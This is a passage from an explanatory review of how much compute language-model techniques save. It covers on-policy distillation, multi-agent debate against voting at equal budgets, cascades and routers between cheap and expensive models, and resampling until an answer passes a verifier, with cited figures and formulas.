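The objection looks wrong for reasoning, at least as a general rule. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with smaller models trained on R1's written answers. According to figures that Thinking Machines Lab cites, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on 800,000 such examples scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and a 14-billion-parameter student scored 69.7%. Each problem has a single correct numerical answer, so a student can't score well by copying only its teacher's style.

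These students may have had much of the ability already. Thinking Machines Lab distilled a model trained by reinforcement learning back into its own base model using a single mathematics problem. After 5,120 attempts at that problem, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME. One problem cannot teach much mathematics, so distillation probably taught the student to consistently use methods it had learned in pretraining. This would also explain why imitation failed on facts and succeeded on reasoning, since a student can't make better use of a fact it never learned.

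### What on-policy distillation saves

Instead of learning from a stronger model (distillation), a model can improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) counts two forward passes and one backward pass per update for both methods, but distillation uses slightly more compute because the teacher is larger than the student. Any saving must therefore come from fewer updates or shorter answers. When the paper tested a hybrid method, a 4-billion-parameter student quickly picked up its 8-billion-parameter teacher's more concise reasoning. After the initial stage, each step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning, even with the teacher running. The comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

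The best-known comparison of compute use comes from Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 technical report, whose figures Thinking Machines Lab reprints. The report compares two methods, both starting from a student model that had already trained on a teacher model's written answers.

| Measure | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
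| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the chip time, but the 1,800 hours don't include the teacher's own training. If the teacher's reinforcement learning took four times as many hours as the student's would have, distillation would use far more chip time for a single student and would save time overall only with five or more students.

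Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate the result with its own set-up. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from a 32-billion-parameter teacher model, and the trained model scored 60% on AIME. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that further training on the teacher's written answers would have needed 2 million prompts to reach the same score, and that distillation used 9 to 30 times less compute. The lower figure assumes that the written answers already exist, while the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them.

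This range depends on several choices. The 2-million-prompt run is an extrapolation, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so ten percentage points is three problems. The figures also leave out the training on the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Including it lowers the saving to between 3.4 and 4.4 times. The company counts the compute for running the teacher during on-policy distillation at the 32-billion-parameter rate, but the teacher it actually used was Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the model it was training. The experiment shows how little compute a developer needs to recover a capability that a model of the same size already has.

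Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original base model. Distillation reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer updates. The company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute, because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. But the teacher had to be trained first, so producing both models took 101–102% of the compute used for reinforcement learning alone, and the extra 1–2% only produced a second model at the teacher's level. The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and copying that strategy takes little compute once it has been found.

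### Students that pass their teachers

If a small model could do the searching and a large model could copy what it found, this might save compute even when training the most capable model. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 500 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained a teacher of each size by reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems, distilled each teacher into students of all five sizes, and measured accuracy on 6,300 other problems.

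Every student larger than its teacher outperformed it. The smallest teacher scored 39.8%, and its 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter students peaked at 61.4%, 72.7% and 77.7%. The students already had much of this ability before they learned from the teacher, since the largest seems to have started at roughly 72%. Bao and colleagues also cite work on pretraining in which small teachers improved larger students. Busbridge and colleagues also found that larger students outperformed their teachers, but only when training was limited. With enough tokens, the students' loss rose back towards the teacher's.

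The 14-billion-parameter student improved when the smallest teacher graded its text but got worse when it imitated that teacher's text. Training first on the teacher's written answers lowered the student's accuracy by 32 points, to about the teacher's level. On-policy distillation afterwards didn't repair the damage, and the student peaked 19.4 points lower than it did without that first stage. A likely reason is that grading only changes how often the student uses each of its own approaches.

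Larger teachers helped only up to about the student's own size. The 500-million-parameter student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but at 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one. Bao and colleagues fitted a law to the student's remaining error:

1 − G = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^0.27 × (1 − G_T)^0.95

G and G_T are the accuracies of the student and teacher, and N_S and N_T are their sizes in billions of parameters, with N_T capped at the student's size. The positive exponent on N_T means that, of two equally accurate teachers, the smaller one is better. A test of this prediction used a 3-billion-parameter teacher whose training was stopped early, when it scored 66.0%. A 7-billion-parameter student peaked at 73.8% with this teacher, but reached 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored only 63.6%.

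This makes it hard to work up from small models to large ones by distillation alone. Bao and colleagues built chains in which only the smallest model was trained with reinforcement learning and each student became the next one's teacher. Every chain did slightly worse than distilling directly from the smallest model. At 14 billion parameters, the longest chain peaked at 76.8%, compared with 77.7% for direct distillation.

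Rewarding the student for the changes reinforcement learning had made to the teacher, instead of for resembling the teacher, raised the direct result to 79.9%. That is still well below the roughly 87% the 14-billion-parameter model reached through its own reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether learning from the weak teacher takes much less compute when there is only one large student to train. Bao and colleagues did not compare compute, but the student still has to write its own answers and train on them, and the distillation runs lasted up to 580 updates, as many as the reinforcement learning runs whose length they report.

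## Tests of several models working together on an equal budget

Groups of language models often score higher than one model answering alone, but they also use more compute. Five models that debate for two rounds make ten calls, and early studies usually compared them with a single call. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, point out that the papers that introduced debate and mixture of agents both used baselines of this kind. A gain measured this way mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of extra compute. Sample voting also turns extra compute into accuracy, without any discussion, so a fair test gives it the same budget as the group.

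### The price of a debate in votes

Suppose an answer makes up half the tokens of a sample (prompt plus answer). By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, five participants debating for two rounds then use as many tokens as 20 independent samples. Their ten calls count as ten samples, and the 20 answers they read in the second round count as ten more. The debate should therefore have to beat a vote over 20 independent samples.

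A third round raises the compute used to the equivalent of 35 samples, and five rounds use the equivalent of 65. These figures assume that each prompt repeats only the previous round. If each prompt repeats the whole discussion so far, five rounds use the equivalent of 150 samples.

A test can be informative even if the budgets don't match exactly. If a vote uses no more compute than the group and does at least as well, the group has gained nothing from discussion. To show a gain, the group must beat a baseline that used at least as much compute.

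### An audit of nine studies

In the same preprint, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 group configurations from nine published studies. In the five studies that reported both a single answer and a sampled baseline, groups beat the single answer in 123 comparisons but failed to beat the sampled baseline in 53 of those. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, groups were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Of the 516 configurations, 356 failed to beat a baseline that used no more of the relevant resource, and 51 beat one that used at least as much. The data were inconclusive for the other 109.

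The average is a poor guide to what a well-chosen group can do. Groups in the same collection averaged 3.2 points below even a single answer, so many of the designs must fail. One paper supplies 180 of the configurations, and leaving it out shrinks the 4.2-point deficit to 2.9. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits of claims about groups. Most of the 53 wins that vanished were within statistical noise to begin with. In the two studies that enforced an equal limit on some resource, the average deficit was only 1.2 points.

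### Voting against debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debate within the same runs. Five copies of a model answered each question and then debated. The vote counted only their answers from before the debate, so it used a fraction of the debate's compute. Across seven benchmarks and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 67.0% for one answer, 74.7% for the vote and 71.5% for two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell to 69.1% after five rounds. When a central agent merged the others' answers in each round, accuracy after two rounds was 63.2%, lower than for a single answer.

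Much of the gap between voting and debate comes from simple arithmetic, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% by voting and 76% after a two-round debate. Without that test, Qwen scores about 73% with either method, and the two methods are 2.5 points apart for Llama 3.1 8B. So debate did little harm on most of these tasks, but it used several times the compute of a vote for no clear benefit.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one whenever a participant gives that answer. Suppose every agent starts with a tally of six for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Five answers drawn at those odds will include, on average, three right and two wrong, which brings the tallies to nine and six, still 60% right. A single debate may move agents towards the right answer or away from it, but the average share for the right answer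 stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

The proof assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, which advocates of debate would dispute. If models can recognise a sound argument more easily than they can produce one, debate should raise average accuracy. Choi and colleagues improved their debates by changing the rules so that correct answers had more influence, but ordinary debate between copies of these models didn't reliably produce that improvement.

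Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared the methods by measured token use, running Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. Given the uncertainty in these results, debate could still be up to 3.5 points better than voting at equal token use. Mixture of agents was clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below voting with the same number of tokens.

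In a control for this experiment, the participants read messages about a different question and reached 55.0% accuracy, so relevant messages added only 1.7 points. After debate, all five participants agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when the five answers were independent. Stopping after the first round and taking a vote would have saved 78% of the tokens and lost less than one point of accuracy.

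### Equal thinking tokens

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Tran and Kiela gave one model and several kinds of group the same limit on the tokens used for this working, which they call thinking tokens. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the limit. The questions required combining several facts, such as who directed a film and where that director was born. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential group, a planner splits the question into steps and passes the results from one worker to the next.

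| Limit on thinking tokens | One model | Sequential group | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Some groups of models lead at a budget of 100 tokens, but that is too few for either a group or a single model to reason usefully. From 500 tokens on, a single model has the highest average. Debate nearly catches up at large budgets, mostly because the single model has stopped improving.

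The comparison favors the groups because an equal token limit doesn't mean equal use. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly half as many thinking tokens alone as it did in a sequential group. The limit also didn't count the messages that models in a group had to read from one another. When a single model stops early, its score doesn't measure what it could do with the full budget. Asking the Gemini models to consider several interpretations before answering often raised their solo scores.

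The two methods get different questions wrong more often than their average scores suggest. Of about 1,175 questions in the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 correctly alone and 337 as a sequential group, but 72 of the group's correct answers were to questions that the single model got wrong. A perfect judge choosing between the two would have reached 39%, compared with 33% for the single model. Without a reliable way to recognise the answers that only the group gets right, using the group loses more correct answers than it gains.

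Groups also did better when the text was badly damaged, as the theory about poorly used context predicts. Tran and Kiela found that the single model beat the sequential group when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but fell behind it at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single model's lead but did not remove it.

### Tasks that divide into parts

All these tests gave every participant the same short question. Agents (models that use tools over many steps) can also divide the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows the relative change in accuracy when a group replaces a single agent, across four group designs.

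| Benchmark | Task | Worst design | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

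Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. With a coordinator that assigned the parts and combined the results, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. PlanCraft tasks divide poorly because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. The groups gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although one agent could see everything it needed, and accuracy fell from 56.8% to between 17.0% and 34.6%.

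The gain in finance came mostly from parallel work rather than communication. In one design, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their outputs. That alone raised accuracy to about 55%, accounting for 20 of the 28 points gained. Kim and colleagues did not test a vote over complete attempts by single agents, so their results can't show how much of the rest a vote would have added.

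They also didn't hold compute equal. They matched the maximum number of steps, giving a single agent proportionally more, but the compute they used still differed. By their measure of overhead, the design with a coordinator took nearly four times as many turns as one agent. The finance result shows that a group can do work that one agent does badly, but not that the group needs less compute to do it.

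Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to reduce accuracy once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If that holds generally, groups will help with fewer existing tasks as models improve. But the evidence for an exact threshold is thin. Their formula explains only about 37% of the variation in held-out results, and with six benchmarks it is hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of a task that can't be divided among agents. WorkBench is an exception to the threshold, since one agent scored 62.9% and the best group scored 66.4%. The formula was better at ranking designs, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases.

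The other situation in which discussion could in principle help is when the evidence is split among the agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built an artificial test of this, in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. The evidence they all shared favoured a wrong candidate, and the clues favouring the right one were scattered among them. Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote on about the same budget among agents that each saw only part of the evidence. Both scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private clues in only 6% of cases, and most agents began by naming the wrong candidate and then reinforced one another.

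One model that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the tokens that the group used. When the evidence fits into one prompt, giving it all to one model is much better than having agents exchange it. A group makes more sense when the evidence doesn't fit, or when gathering it takes many separate searches. This experiment used a small model, and stronger ones may share their clues more reliably.

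### Sharing results that a checker has verified

Discussion spreads mistakes as easily as correct results unless something can tell them apart. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, have models write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, and a proof checker tests every step. Their group works as follows:

1. A model writes a program and states conditions that should hold while it runs.
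2. The system turns these into separate claims to prove, and an automatic solver disposes of the easier ones.
3. Several agents work on the remaining claims in parallel.
4. If an agent finds that a claim can't be proved as it stands, it asks for a change to the program. The system then tries to reuse the proofs that still apply.

The agents can build on partial proofs without inheriting errors because the checker has verified each one. Gloeckle and colleagues tested how long to continue one such shared run before starting a second, independent one. With GPT-5, continuing the shared run was the better use of compute up to about 1,200 model calls. For a single agent that kept revising its own attempt, starting over became the better choice after 22 calls.

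This is evidence that a group can keep using compute productively, but not that it beats separate agents. On two benchmarks, independent attempts by single agents solved more problems than the group for three of the four models. Only Gemini 3 Pro did better in the group, by one or two points. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, solved 74.1% of the Verina benchmark with independent attempts and 66.7% with the group. Independent attempts were limited to 512 turns per problem, and the group to 1,024.

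A proof checker also helps independent attempts. One correct proof among 16 attempts is enough, without a majority, because the checker will find it. The group's advantage should therefore appear mainly on problems too long for any single attempt to finish. Gloeckle and colleagues give one suggestive case, a verified version of the sorting algorithm Heapsort, which took 357 agents working on parts of the problem, though people had first divided the algorithm into three parts.

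### Equal runtime instead of equal tokens

The strongest evidence for groups on ordinary questions comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who compared methods by estimated runtime. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and allowed up to about 20 times the estimated runtime of one answer. One answer scored 64.3%, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture of agents 71.4%. In the best mixture, five model instances answered, five instances read and rewrote those answers twice, and a final call produced one answer.

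Measuring the budget by estimated runtime instead of FLOP favours methods that read many tokens. On the hardware the researchers assumed, their formulas imply that writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one, although both use the same FLOP. With prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 500, their largest mixture takes as long as about 20 samples but uses as much FLOP as about 34.

This difference in accounting probably doesn't explain the result, because voting had already levelled off at about ten samples and 14 more votes would have added little. Unlike a vote, a mixture can also choose a correct minority answer or combine parts of several answers in its final call. That helps only if the model is good enough at judging answers, which might explain why the mixture failed with the 8-billion-parameter model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment. But Wunderlich and colleagues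 found some efficient mixtures with an 8-billion-parameter model too. The two experiments also extracted final answers differently. One asked the model which option was most likely, and the other marked unreadable answers as wrong, which may have penalised the longer procedures.

The lead of 2.7 points over voting is also small. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, although testing every method on the same questions makes the differences somewhat more reliable. The researchers also picked the best of many configurations on the same questions they used to score them, which could inflate the lead because mixtures and debates offered more configurations than voting did. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with 20 group designs and no real gain, failing to account for the search among the designs produced a false gain about a quarter of the time.

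If the result holds up, the mixture saves a moderate amount of compute over voting. Three instances and one final call scored 70.1% and, with the same example lengths, use as much FLOP as five samples. Ten votes scored 68.7%. That is a compute multiplier of at least 2 at voting's best accuracy, and no tested number of votes reached the mixture's higher scores. Wunderlich and colleagues still recommend voting for budgets below about three times the compute of one answer.

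### Where the gains flatten

In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, the small mixture just described achieved most of the largest mixture's gain over a single answer (5.8 of 7.1 points) in about a quarter of the runtime. Debate was most accurate with four agents and two rounds, and adding more agents lowered accuracy. When one model repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer, the result scored below the original answer, even though the process used more compute. Mixtures were still improving at the largest size tested, as long as the number of instances and the number of layers grew together.

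Voting stops improving accuracy once it is clear which answer the model gives most often, because more votes can't correct the questions on which that answer is wrong. Further gains require a better model or a way to recognise a correct minority answer. Gloeckle and colleagues, who used a proof checker, saw no plateau over several orders of magnitude of compute.

A larger model was a better use of inference compute than any of these methods. Wunderlich and colleagues repeated their tests with Llama 3.1 8B, which needs about a ninth of the FLOP per token. None of its configurations reached 53%, though some used more compute than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.3%. Earlier work had found that small models with voting could outperform much larger ones. The researchers suggest that storing the parameters at low precision may have hurt their smaller model more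 than the larger one. The comparison leaves out training, which takes about nine times as much compute for the larger model on the same amount of text.

When large models wrote the proposals and the small one composed the final answer, the mixture scored 69.6%. With the roles reversed, it scored 52.9%, so the large model did worse with the small models' proposals than on its own. Adding two small models to a mixture of three large ones also lowered the score.

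How much extra compute helps depends on how hard the question is. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their questions by how often the 70-billion-parameter model solved them in 20 attempts. Using 15 to 20 times the compute raised average accuracy across all the methods from 94.4% to 96.6% on the easy questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on the middle group, and from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hard ones. Most of the compute used on easy questions was wasted, and a system that could identify those questions in advance would save it.

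## Tests of passing work between cheap and expensive models

People send expensive models many questions that a cheap model could answer. A cascade tries the cheap model first and passes the question to an expensive model only if the cheap model's answer fails a check. A router chooses a model before any model answers, so each question needs only one model call, but the router has to estimate difficulty from the question alone.

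### The expected cost

The average cost of a cascade per task is

c + v + eC

c is the price of a cheap call, v the price of checking its answer, e the share of tasks passed on, and C the price of an expensive call. With prices of 1 and 20, free checking and 30% passed on, a task costs 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, a saving of 65%. A router that sent the same 30% to the expensive model would cost 6.7, because those questions skip the cheap call.

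Checks are rarely free or perfect. The table uses the same prices, under the assumption that the cheap model solves 70% of tasks and the expensive one solves those and another 20%.

| Check | Share passed on | Cost per task | Saving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect and free | 30% | 7.0 | 65% | 90% |
| Perfect, costs 2 | 30% | 9.0 | 55% | 90% |
| Free, accepts 90% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 31% | 7.2 | 64% | 86% |
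| Free, accepts 60% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 55% | 12.0 | 40% | 88% |

The lenient check keeps almost all of the saving but loses four points of accuracy. The stricter check recovers two of those points but rejects so many correct answers that the saving drops to 40%.

Harder tasks reduce the saving further. If the cheap model solves only 20% of them, a task costs 17 on average even with a perfect, free check, a saving of 15%. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) also objects to cascades on the grounds that small models often fail on complex tasks and each failure triggers a full call to the large model.

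Most tests measure savings in money, and prices can differ between models by much more than compute does. The cascade in the first row would save 59% of compute if its two models differed ninefold in FLOP per token, as models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters do.

### FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) built cascades of three models from 12 commercial ones. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, scored each answer, and an optimiser chose the models, their order and the score needed to accept an answer. One task was to predict the direction of the gold price from a news headline. The cascade first sent the headline to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to another small model, and then to GPT-4 if that answer also scored too low. This cost a fifth as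 much as GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The cascade could be more accurate because the models made different mistakes, and on up to 6% of all headlines a given cheap model was right where GPT-4 was wrong.

The paper's best-known figure is a 98% saving at GPT-4's accuracy. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a different setting of the same method. The saving was 73% on a set of legal sentences and 59% on reading comprehension. A 98% saving means the cascade can have called GPT-4 for no more than about 2% of the headlines, so the cheap models answered nearly all of them. The method also needs labelled examples that resemble the questions to come. A developer with such examples could train a small classifier on the headlines directly, which would be a harder baseline to beat than GPT-4.

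In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The router estimates the probability that GPT-4 would give a better answer than Mixtral 8x7B, an open model at about a hundredth of the price, and sends the question to GPT-4 if that probability is above a threshold. The table shows the best router on each test at the point where it closed half the performance gap between the two models. The savings are relative to using GPT-4 alone and are calculated from the prices in the paper.

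| Test | Questions sent to GPT-4 | Router's score | GPT-4's score | Saving over GPT-4 alone | Saving over random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (conversation) | 13% | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.0 times | 3.66 times |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 35% | 75 | 81 | 2.8 times | 1.41 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34% | 75 | 86 | 2.9 times | 1.49 times |

The last column gives the savings that Ong and colleagues report. Random routing is the baseline because sending some questions to each model at random already produces a score between theirs. The router improved on this only modestly in knowledge and mathematics, and by even less when the target score was closer to GPT-4's. To close 80% of the gap between the two models on MMLU, the best router sent 70% of questions to GPT-4, compared with 80% for random routing.

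Describing the MT Bench result as "95% of GPT-4's quality" also makes the gap seem smaller than it is, since Mixtral alone would score nearly 90% by the same measure. The routers added at most 0.4% to the cost of GPT-4, but they needed training data that resembled the test. Trained on the votes alone, they did little better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

### Routers on larger sets of models

Tokens have become much cheaper since those tests, and developers can now choose among many more models. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 datasets. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All did far worse than an oracle that always picks the right model, mainly because they failed to find the models that could answer a given question.

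*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates how much such an oracle could save. Choosing the best model for each question would match the most accurate single model at 85% lower cost, or make 54% fewer errors if cost didn't matter. If a free and perfect judge instead picked an answer after the models had replied, errors would fall by 66% with one attempt and 82% with ten. No working router has reached these upper limits. The gap between them and the benchmark results suggests that models complement one another well, but that it is hard to predict from a question which model will answer it correctly.

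### A local reader and a remote director

Cheap and expensive models can also share the work on a single question. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, a project based mostly at Stanford, tested this on questions about long financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. A small model on the user's own computer has the document, and GPT-4o, which runs remotely and charges per token, never reads the whole of it. Their main method, MinionS, has three steps:

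1. GPT-4o reads the question and writes a short program. The program cuts the document into chunks and pairs them with simple instructions, such as "extract the total revenue for 2015".
2. The local model carries out these jobs in parallel and abstains when a chunk is irrelevant.
3. GPT-4o reads the remaining results and either answers the question or starts another round.

| System | Accuracy | Remote cost per question |
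|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| MinionS, local Llama with 8 billion parameters | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| MinionS, local Llama with 3 billion parameters | 66.2% | $0.052 |
| Open-ended chat between GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter model | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| The 8-billion-parameter model alone | 44.4% | $0 |

MinionS cut costs by 82% and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. The chat version was cheaper still but much less accurate, because the local model handled long texts and multi-part instructions poorly. A local model with 1 billion parameters was too weak for either method, and MinionS reached only half of GPT-4o's accuracy with it.

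Narayan and colleagues count the local model's work as free, so the saving is in money paid to the remote provider, not necessarily in compute. The local model reads the whole document once for each instruction that applies to all of it. With 16 such instructions, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as many FLOP on the document as a 128-billion-parameter model reading it once. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so total compute may have gone up or down.

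On the financial reports, GPT-4o did better when a keyword search selected 50 or more passages for it than when it read the full report. Another form of search matched MinionS's balance of cost and accuracy on these reports. Search did worse than MinionS at summarising novels, where the relevant material is spread throughout the text.

### Resampling until an answer passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a cheap model could replace an expensive one by trying again until an answer passed a check. The models wrote short programs. The check was the HumanEval benchmark's limited set of tests, and the researchers used a much more thorough set to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the check, those by weaker models were more likely to be wrong.

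This means that a weak model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted answers that are right, however many times it tries. If a stronger model does better than that in one attempt, no amount of compute for resampling will let the weak model catch up. Several of the models tested couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy for this reason.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending with a right answer after N attempts at a task, if the system picks at random among the accepted ones:

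(φp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = φp + ψ(1 − p)

p is the chance that one attempt is right, and φ and ψ are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1. The first is the ceiling. With the earlier example of a generator that is right 20% of the time and a verifier with rates of 90% and 10%, one attempt succeeds 18% of the time, five attempts 54% and ten attempts 66%. A million attempts would reach 69%.

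The best number of attempts can be well below the point where accuracy levels off, because a wrong answer that passes may do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even if compute was free. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be faulty. In security-critical work, the penalty could be so high that the weak model should not try at all.

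These results come from simple programming tasks with human-written tests. Iyengar confirmed the general pattern on three programming benchmarks but also found that wrong programs pass the tests more often when a stronger model writes them, which seems to contradict the pattern. On HumanEval, the pass rate for wrong programs rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. At these rates, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

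More checking raises the highest accuracy achievable only if the checks make different mistakes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. A majority vote of nine judge calls did no better than a single call on those problems, although it gained as much as 4.8 points on graduate-level science questions.

Neither study rules out savings from using a cheap model. Iyengar also compared models at equal budgets, counting one sample from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as one unit and one from the 70-billion-parameter version as about eight. With four units per mathematics problem and a simulated verifier, three samples from the small model reached 36%, while a single sample from the large model exceeded the budget. At large budgets, using only the strongest model was close to the best choice. On a harder programming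 benchmark with real tests, it scored 0.3 points lower on average than a planned mixture of models, a difference within the noise.

A proof checker isn't subject to the ceiling because it accepts no wrong proofs. Results on mathematics problems suggest how much that could help. Given up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, the small Llama model got at least one right answer on 98% of them, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

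### A million steps with small models

Voting works much better when each question is tiny. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Cognizant AI Lab, applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to produce a whole solution mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

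Their system chose each move separately, using calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. Each call gave the model the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

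If p is the chance that one sample is right, s the number of steps and k the required lead, the chance of a perfect run is at least

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With an error rate of 1% per sample, a lead of three gives a 34% chance of completing the million steps, and a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so total cost grows as s × ln s. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the cost by about 2,000, which is about twice the increase in steps.

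This favourable growth depends on giving each call one step. If each call handles m steps, the votes must agree on the whole sequence, which multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m − 1). At a 1% error rate per step, ten steps per call raise the cost by 9%, a hundred multiply it by 2.7, and a thousand multiply it by about 23,000.

Cheap calls replaced a stronger model here. In preliminary tests, small models made about as few errors per step as more expensive reasoning models, so several votes from a small model cost less than one answer from a large one. But the prompt supplied the strategy, people had defined the steps in advance, and the system could compare two moves by exact match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program also solves the puzzle with almost no compute. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan, not whether they can find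 one.

Voting would also have failed if the model had been more likely to give a wrong move than the right one at even one of the million steps. The errors were mostly scattered, and in two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both. But one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. A software project has few steps as uniform as these, and two correct pieces of code rarely match word for word.

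In the puzzle, agreement between samples was a nearly perfect checker. Without a reliable checker, a combination of cheap and expensive models should do about as well as the expensive model alone, and save money or compute only on tasks the cheap one can already do. Even then, this saves only on running the models, since someone still has to train the expensive one for the remaining tasks.

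## Experiments on retraining models on their own checked answers

A developer with no better model to learn from can have its own model attempt many problems, then check the attempts and train the model on those that pass. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts. How much compute this method saves depends on how many rounds of retraining keep improving the model, and on whether large models gain more than small ones.

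### Sample, check, train, repeat

The basic loop needs a set of problems with known answers.

1. The model writes several solutions to every problem.
2. A check discards solutions with a wrong final answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rest.
4. The improved model writes new solutions, and the cycle starts again.

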